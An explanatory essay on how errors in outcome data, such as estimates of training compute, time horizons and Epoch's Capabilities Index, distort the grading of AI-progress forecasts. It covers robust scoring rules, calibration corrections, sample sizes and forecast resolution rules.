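Cov(*f*, *e*) is the covariance, which is positive if the forecasts tend to be high when the measurement errors are high. A positive covariance lowers the measured error of a forecaster whose mistakes match the errors in the data.

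For example, suppose a database's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. Forecaster A uses the same sources and methods as the database, so her forecasts contain all of its errors, plus her own, which have a standard deviation of 0.2. Forecaster B works independently and typically misses by 0.3.

| | Real typical miss | Measured typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A, same source | 0.36 | 0.20 |
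| Forecaster B, independent | 0.30 | 0.42 |

B is the better forecaster but appears twice as bad. Collecting more outcomes from the same database would only make the grader more confident that B is worse.

Forecasts could share errors with Epoch's compute estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3, which rely partly on xAI's comparisons with GPT-4. If the GPT-4 leak overstated that model's compute, both Epoch's estimates and a forecast extrapolated from the leaked figure may be too high. Compute values imputed from benchmark scores are the extreme case, because the outcome is calculated from the relationship being tested.

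A grader can check for shared errors by repeating the test on outcomes from a separate source, such as the parameter and training-token counts that some developers publish for their AI models. If the leading model of AI progress loses its lead on these outcomes, the lead probably came from shared errors. This check is imperfect because developers who publish such details may differ from those who don't.

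### Which scoring rules keep the ranking

The result about random errors holds for squared misses, but not for every scoring method. Financial economists discovered this when they graded forecasts of volatility, the variance of an asset's returns. Nobody can observe volatility, even afterwards. The square of a day's return estimates it correctly on average, but if returns are normal, the estimate's typical error is 1.4 times the true value.

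Hansen and Lunde (2006), in *Consistent ranking of volatility models*, found a condition under which such estimates give the same ranking as the true values would. Let *L*(*x*, *f*) be the penalty for forecasting *f* when the true value is *x*. For small errors, the penalty that the grader calculates is roughly

*L*(*y*, *f*) ≈ *L*(*x*, *f*) + *L*′*e* + ½*L*″*e*²,

where *L*′ and *L*″ are the first and second derivatives of *L* with respect to *x*. On average the middle term is zero. The last term is not zero, but if *L*″ doesn't depend on the forecast, it adds the same amount for everyone and the ranking survives. For the squared miss (*x* − *f*)², *L*″ is always 2.

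In *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, Patton (2011) calls penalties with this property "robust" and derives the complete class of them. There are infinitely many, including QLIKE, log *f* + *x*/*f*, which depends on the ratio of the outcome *x* to the forecast *f*. Among penalties that depend only on the difference between the two, only the squared miss is robust.

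The average absolute miss is therefore not robust, even though it is popular because a few extreme outcomes affect it less. Suppose forecaster A is exactly right nine times out of ten and misses by 1 the tenth time, while forecaster B always misses by 0.15. A's average absolute miss is 0.10 and B's is 0.15. Adding normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the outcomes raises the averages to 0.32 for A and 0.27 for B, which reverses their order. The errors remove most of the difference in average absolute miss between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 0.15, but they barely change the average for a forecast that is off by 1.

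When the errors in the outcomes are lopsided, a test can rank a perfect forecast below a biased one. Patton showed that when squared daily returns are used in place of the true variance, the forecast with the lowest average absolute error is less than half the true variance. Scoring by squared proportional error instead favours a forecast at least three times the true variance. In his simple model of share prices, estimating each day's variance from five-minute returns (78 per trading day) removed almost all of this distortion.

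The errors also have to average zero on the scale the grader uses. An estimate of training compute that is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low has an average error of zero in logarithms, but not in FLOP. If errors are normally distributed in logarithms and average zero on that scale, the estimates are too high in FLOP, on average, by 25% for the Confident grade, a factor of 2.7 for Likely and 8.8 for Speculative. Scoring by squared misses in plain FLOP would therefore favour forecasters who predict too much compute, while scoring by squared misses in logarithms would keep forecasters in the right order. The reverse holds for volatility, because squared returns are right on average in plain units, not in logarithms.

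Robust penalties can rank the same forecasts differently, so a grader still has to decide which kinds of miss are worst. Patton compared two forecasts for the volatility of IBM's shares. RiskMetrics, a widely used weighted average of past squared returns, scored significantly better under QLIKE, while a plain 60-day average scored slightly better under squared error. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, found that two robust penalties can produce completely contradictory rankings.

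A stable ranking of models is also weak evidence that a measured rate of change is reliable. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to adjust for the quality of the models. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or 52%. Removing the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost identical (0.998, where 1 would be a perfect match) but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year. A shift of that size would make the annual fall either 21% or 70%, depending on its direction. The rate changed because it depends on the distances between models, which changed even though their order barely did.

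### Correct ranges that look too narrow

Forecasters often give a range as well as a single value. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many questions, the true value lies inside her 90% ranges 90% of the time. Errors in the outcomes push some observed values outside these ranges, so a well-calibrated forecaster looks overconfident.

Suppose the true values scatter around a forecaster's predictions with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, and she knows this. Her 90% range extends 1.645 × 0.3 = 0.49 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3.1, to each side of her prediction. Errors in the outcomes, with standard deviation *σ*, increase the standard deviation of the observed values around her predictions to √(0.3² + *σ*²), so fewer of them fall within her range.

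| Grade of the outcomes | Error (standard deviation) | Observed values inside the range | Range needed to contain 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect data | 0 | 90% | a factor of 3.1 |
| Confident | 0.29 | 76% | a factor of 4.9 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 53% | a factor of 13 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 39% | a factor of 37 |

A grader who ignores the errors would tell her to widen her ranges. If she did so with Likely data, her new ranges would contain the observed value 90% of the time and the true value almost always, so they would be far too wide as ranges for the true value.

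Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, described the same problem for weather forecasts. Meteorologists use "proper" scoring rules, which on average give the best score to a forecaster who states her real beliefs. When the observations contain errors, these rules reward good forecasts of the observation rather than of the truth. The scores also change with the quality of the observations. Estimates of frontier training compute have become less certain, so a forecaster whose typical miss from the true value stayed at 0.3 orders of magnitude would seem to get much worse. Her measured miss would be 0.42 against Confident data and 0.95 against Speculative data.

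Forecasters can also use the calculation to excuse overconfidence. A 90% range that contains 53% of the observed values could come from a good forecaster and data rated Likely, or from an overconfident forecaster and accurate data. To tell which, the grader needs an estimate of the measurement error that doesn't come from the forecasts.

### Telling two growth rates apart

Most disputes about AI progress concern rates, such as whether training compute grows fourfold or fivefold a year. If two models start from the same known value and predict these two rates, then after two years one predicts 16-fold growth and the other 25-fold. The predictions differ by log₁₀(25/16) = 0.19 orders of magnitude, which is less than the standard deviation of a single Confident estimate.

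Averaging helps if the errors are independent. The average of *n* estimates has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. For the two predictions to be two standard errors apart, *n* has to be at least

(2*σ*/0.19)².

The table gives the result, along with two variations.

| Grade | After two years | After two years, with real scatter of 0.2 | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Likely | 40 | 44 | 10 |
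| Speculative | 88 | 92 | 22 |

The first column assumes that the starting value is known exactly, that the errors are normal, independent and zero on average, and that each data point is a model whose true compute lies exactly on the trend. Real models scatter around the trend, so the second column adds scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude. The assumption about the number of data points is harder to relax. Only one model at a time can have the largest training run, so nobody could collect 40 independent estimates of it. A grader would need many models that the same trend is supposed to describe.

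If the true rate is fivefold, a test with just enough data to put the fourfold and fivefold predictions two standard errors apart will still fail to reject the fourfold rate about half the time. To have an 80% chance of rejecting it at the usual 5% level, a grader needs 18, 78 or 172 data points after two years.

Waiting is often easier than collecting more data. The gap between the predictions grows in proportion to time, so doubling the wait cuts the number of estimates needed to about a quarter. Better data help just as much. In such an average, one Confident estimate carries as much information as about ten Speculative ones, so it makes sense to concentrate on the few models with published details.

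None of this reduces a shared error. If all the estimates contain the same unknown error with a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.26), the standard error of their average is

√(*σ*²/*n* + 0.1²),

which is always above 0.1. Two standard errors are then more than 0.2, and the predictions are only 0.19 apart. No number of models can separate them after two years. After three years the gap is 0.29, and 8 Confident estimates would be enough.

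An uncertain starting value has the same effect as a shared error, because it shifts both predictions together. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.22. If a grader starts both trends from GPT-4, the predictions take more than four and a half years to move two standard errors apart, even with unlimited and perfect data on later models. It would take less time if the later estimates contained the same error as the GPT-4 figure, because part of that error would cancel in the growth rate.

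### Errors in a predictor

Forecasting models also use uncertain inputs, and errors in the inputs have a different effect from errors in the outcome. When an analyst fits a straight line that predicts benchmark scores from training compute, random errors in the scores only scatter the points around the line, but random errors in compute make the line too flat.

To see why, consider the models with the highest listed compute. Some of them really used that much, and others are there because somebody overestimated them. The second kind score lower than models with so much compute should, which pulls down the right end of the line. At the left end, underestimated models pull it up. If the true values of log compute have a standard deviation of *s* and the errors one of *σ*, the fitted slope is on average the true slope multiplied by

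*s*²/(*s*² + *σ*²).

With a true spread of 1 order of magnitude and an error of 0.6, about that of the Likely grade, the multiplier is 1/1.36 = 0.74, so the line loses about a quarter of its slope. If ten times as much compute really adds 10 points to a score, the fitted line shows 7.4. A forecast for a model with a hundred times as much compute would then be about 5 points too low, and someone reading a backtest might mistake that gap for unexpectedly fast progress.

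Dividing the fitted slope by the multiplier corrects the flattening, but only if the analyst knows the size of the errors. An analyst would correct the same slope of 7.4 to 7.8 if they took the data to be Confident, and to 18.6 if they took them to be Speculative. SIMEX, the method METR used for its human times, also requires knowing the size of the errors. Dividing by the multiplier further assumes that the errors are unrelated to the scores, which isn't true when compute values are imputed from the scores.

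Trends over time avoid the problem because release dates are known almost exactly. This is one advantage of forecasting from dates instead of compute, even though compute is closer to a cause of progress.

### Adjusting the score for the error

Ferro proposed correcting the scoring rule itself so that a forecaster's score, averaged over the possible measurement errors, equals the score they would have received against the true value. For squared misses, the correction is to subtract the variance of the measurement error, *σ*².

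Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, give the corrected version of the logarithmic score, which also takes the width of the forecast into account. For a normal forecast with centre *m* and standard deviation *s*, and leaving out a constant, it is

log *s* + [(*y* − *m*)² − *σ*²] / (2*s*²).

Lower scores are better. Because of the −*σ*² term, the forecaster gets her best average score by stating how uncertain she is about the true value. Without it, she would do best by widening her forecast to fit the observations.

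The corrected score of a single forecast can look absurd. Suppose a forecaster predicts a log compute of 25.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the Likely estimate turns out to be 26.0. The fraction in the formula is 1.39 without the correction and −0.66 with it, which is lower than the 0 she would get for predicting the true value exactly. The correction makes some forecasts look too good and others too bad, and these errors cancel out on average, so only the average over many forecasts is meaningful.

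Overestimating the measurement error is a more serious danger. If the outcomes are accurate enough to be Confident but the grader subtracts the variance for Likely, the average of the term in square brackets is negative even for a well-calibrated forecaster. Dividing a negative average by a smaller *s*² improves the score, so forecasters can improve their scores without limit by narrowing their forecasts. Epoch's grades can overstate the error in compute, so a grader who used them directly could run into this problem.

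Yes-or-no questions allow a similar correction, for which Ferro gives a general method. His examples include forecasts of tornadoes and of ice forming on aircraft. In AI, the question might be whether a model used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a forecaster gives this a probability of 90%, and the grader's classification is wrong 20% of the time in either direction. The ordinary Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), is 0.01 after a yes and 0.81 after a no. The corrected scores are −0.26 and 1.08. If the model really did exceed the threshold, the grader says yes 80% of the time, and the average is

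0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077 = 0.01,

exactly what an error-free classification would have given. The more often the grader is wrong, the further the corrected scores spread apart. At an error rate of 50% the correction breaks down, because the classification then contains no information.

Naveau and Bessac suggest averaging the ordinary score over the true values that are plausible given the observed one, instead of subtracting something from the score. They proved that the resulting score never varies more than Ferro's, so a grader can learn as much from fewer forecasts. But the grader needs to know the size of the measurement errors and have a prior, which is a distribution for the true values before the observation.

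The prior can dominate the result. Suppose a grader expects log compute of about 25.5 based on past growth, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and then sees a Likely estimate of 26.0. The best guess for the true value is only 25.6, because the prior gets four-fifths of the weight. If the prior comes from a historical trend, the corrected value has a milder form of the circularity in imputed compute.

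Corrections of this kind are still unusual even in meteorology, which has far more data than AI forecasting. Bessac and Naveau (2021) write in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* that few studies of forecast evaluation have dealt with errors in the data used to check forecasts.

### Keeping old versions of the data

Economists have a simpler remedy for errors that come from revisions. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark collected old releases of US economic statistics so that researchers can see the numbers as they stood in a particular quarter (*A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, 2001).

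Which vintage of the outcome to use depends on the purpose of the test. The latest estimate is usually closest to the truth, so it is better for judging whether a model describes the world. An early estimate can be fairer to a forecaster who promised to predict a published number. In either case, the starting value and the outcome should be on the same scale, as METR's change of tasks in January 2026 showed.

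Comparing stored versions of the data also helps to estimate the size of the errors. For six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, METR's January revision changed the time horizons by a root mean square of 0.19 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.6. A grader who subtracts an error variance could start from such a figure. It is probably too low, because the revision doesn't reveal errors that both versions share, such as those in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

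An archive would contain little for much of the data on AI. Nobody has published a revised figure for Claude Opus 4's compute, and if OpenAI never discloses GPT-4's compute, successive versions of that estimate will show only how outsiders' views changed.

### Grading against a range

When the error is large and nobody can reduce it, a grader can treat the outcome as a range instead of a single value. A forecast outside the range counts as wrong, and one inside it stays undecided. This requires only an honest estimate of the range, and it keeps the grader from crediting or faulting a forecast over a difference that the data can't show.

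The drawback is that many bad forecasts pass. Suppose compute really grew fourfold a year for two years, and an estimate of the Confident grade is exactly right. The range allows any growth rate from 2.3-fold to 6.9-fold a year. With a Speculative estimate, it would allow anything from a decline of a quarter a year to 22-fold growth a year.

Some good forecasts also fail. The 90% range around an estimated outcome misses the true value a tenth of the time, so a forecaster who got 15 outcomes exactly right would have a 79% chance of at least one apparent failure if the errors are independent. A grader checking many forecasts should expect a few such failures.

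Ranges are more useful for comparing two forecasts. The closer forecast is the one on the same side of the midpoint as the true value. Kumar and Manning's median for the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 was 24, and Epoch's was about 30, so the midpoint is about 27. If a grader could establish only that the true number was between 20 and 40, either forecast could be closer. A range of 30 to 50 is just as wide, but Epoch's forecast would be closer to every value in it.

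### Fixing the source and date in advance

Many disputes about outcomes arise because a grader has several published values to choose from. Forecasting questions can prevent these disputes by specifying the source and date beforehand. In weather research, Ramon warned against arbitrarily choosing the reference data for a seasonal forecast and calculated the error this can cause.

*What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, applies such a rule to AI. It matches a question in AI Digest's survey for 2026. The answer will be the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of December 31. If Epoch revises its method, the official scores at the end of the year still count. If the meaning of the scores changes, the resolver may adjust them to be comparable with the earlier ones or declare the question ambiguous.

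That clause became relevant on November 4, when Epoch published a new way of calculating the index. Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. That score falls in the market's 170 to 175 range. The new method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). But one more point would put Fable 5.2 on the boundary with the next range, so a small further revision before the end of the year could decide who wins.

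Naming a source makes the resolution predictable, but it doesn't make the number more accurate. It changes what people forecast, because a trader who thinks AI will reach a certain level must also predict which models Epoch will have tested by December 31 and how it will combine their scores. This is acceptable for a bet, since everybody knows the rules, but someone using the official number to test a model of AI progress still has to ask how far that number may be from the truth.

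### Treating the true value as unknown

Epoch used to calculate a single best-fitting value for each AI system in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and then estimate its uncertainty. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry replaced this method with a Bayesian model, which treats each system's capability as unknown and calculates how probable each possible value is. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) gives the benefits as better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI systems.

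The index borrows a formula from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of an AI system on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and about 35 on WeirdML.

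The model estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, starting from wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty. It allows the scatter of actual scores around expected scores to differ between benchmarks, so noisier benchmarks have less influence on the result. Each system's published index is the average of the probability distribution for its capability, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing that capability if the model's assumptions are correct.

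Epoch computes the index from benchmark scores alone and makes no assumption about how capability depends on release date, developer or training compute. A grader can therefore use the index to test a forecast based on dates or reported compute without the circularity that affects imputed compute.

The distributions can be used to express a comparison as a probability. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The same approach works for forecasts. Suppose somebody predicted that the best model of 2026 would have a capability of at least 175. Fable 5.2 is then estimated at 174, with an interval extending two points to each side. Grading the prediction against the estimate alone would mark it wrong, but if the distribution is normal, there is still a 21% chance that Fable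 5.2 is above 175.

Errors in the index can also be expressed as months of progress. Epoch AI found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so one point equals about 26 days. Under the earlier method, the 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 ran from 145.3 to 148.5, a width equal to almost three months of progress.

These intervals do not capture all the uncertainty in the index. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty by construction, and every other interval is relative to them. An error in the measured distance between the two models therefore affects the whole scale. If noisy scores made that distance look 10% too large, all growth rates in index points would be about a tenth too low. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that Epoch may revisit the two fixed points as new models and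 benchmarks come in, so an index value should always be reported with the date of the index version it came from.

The probability distribution that Epoch uses for scores can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. On ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for 99%. A system's other scores limit the effect on its index, but Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement does affect the results. The problem is likely to grow as the best models reach 100% on more benchmarks. Epoch limits it by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

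The Bayesian model also assumes that the errors in different scores are independent. If a developer trains its models with popular benchmarks in mind, or if leaked answers raise many scores at once, the errors are correlated. The capability estimate then includes the shared error, and its interval is too narrow. A statistician could add a term for each developer, but estimating it would require scores free of the same influence.

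Even a perfect estimate of *C* would measure only what the benchmarks have in common. In November, Epoch tested six models, including the two that lead its index, on real tasks from its own staff's work. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, none of them met the standard Epoch sets for employees. A forecast about AI replacing such employees has to be tested against performance on real work like this, which can't be measured by adjusting the index.
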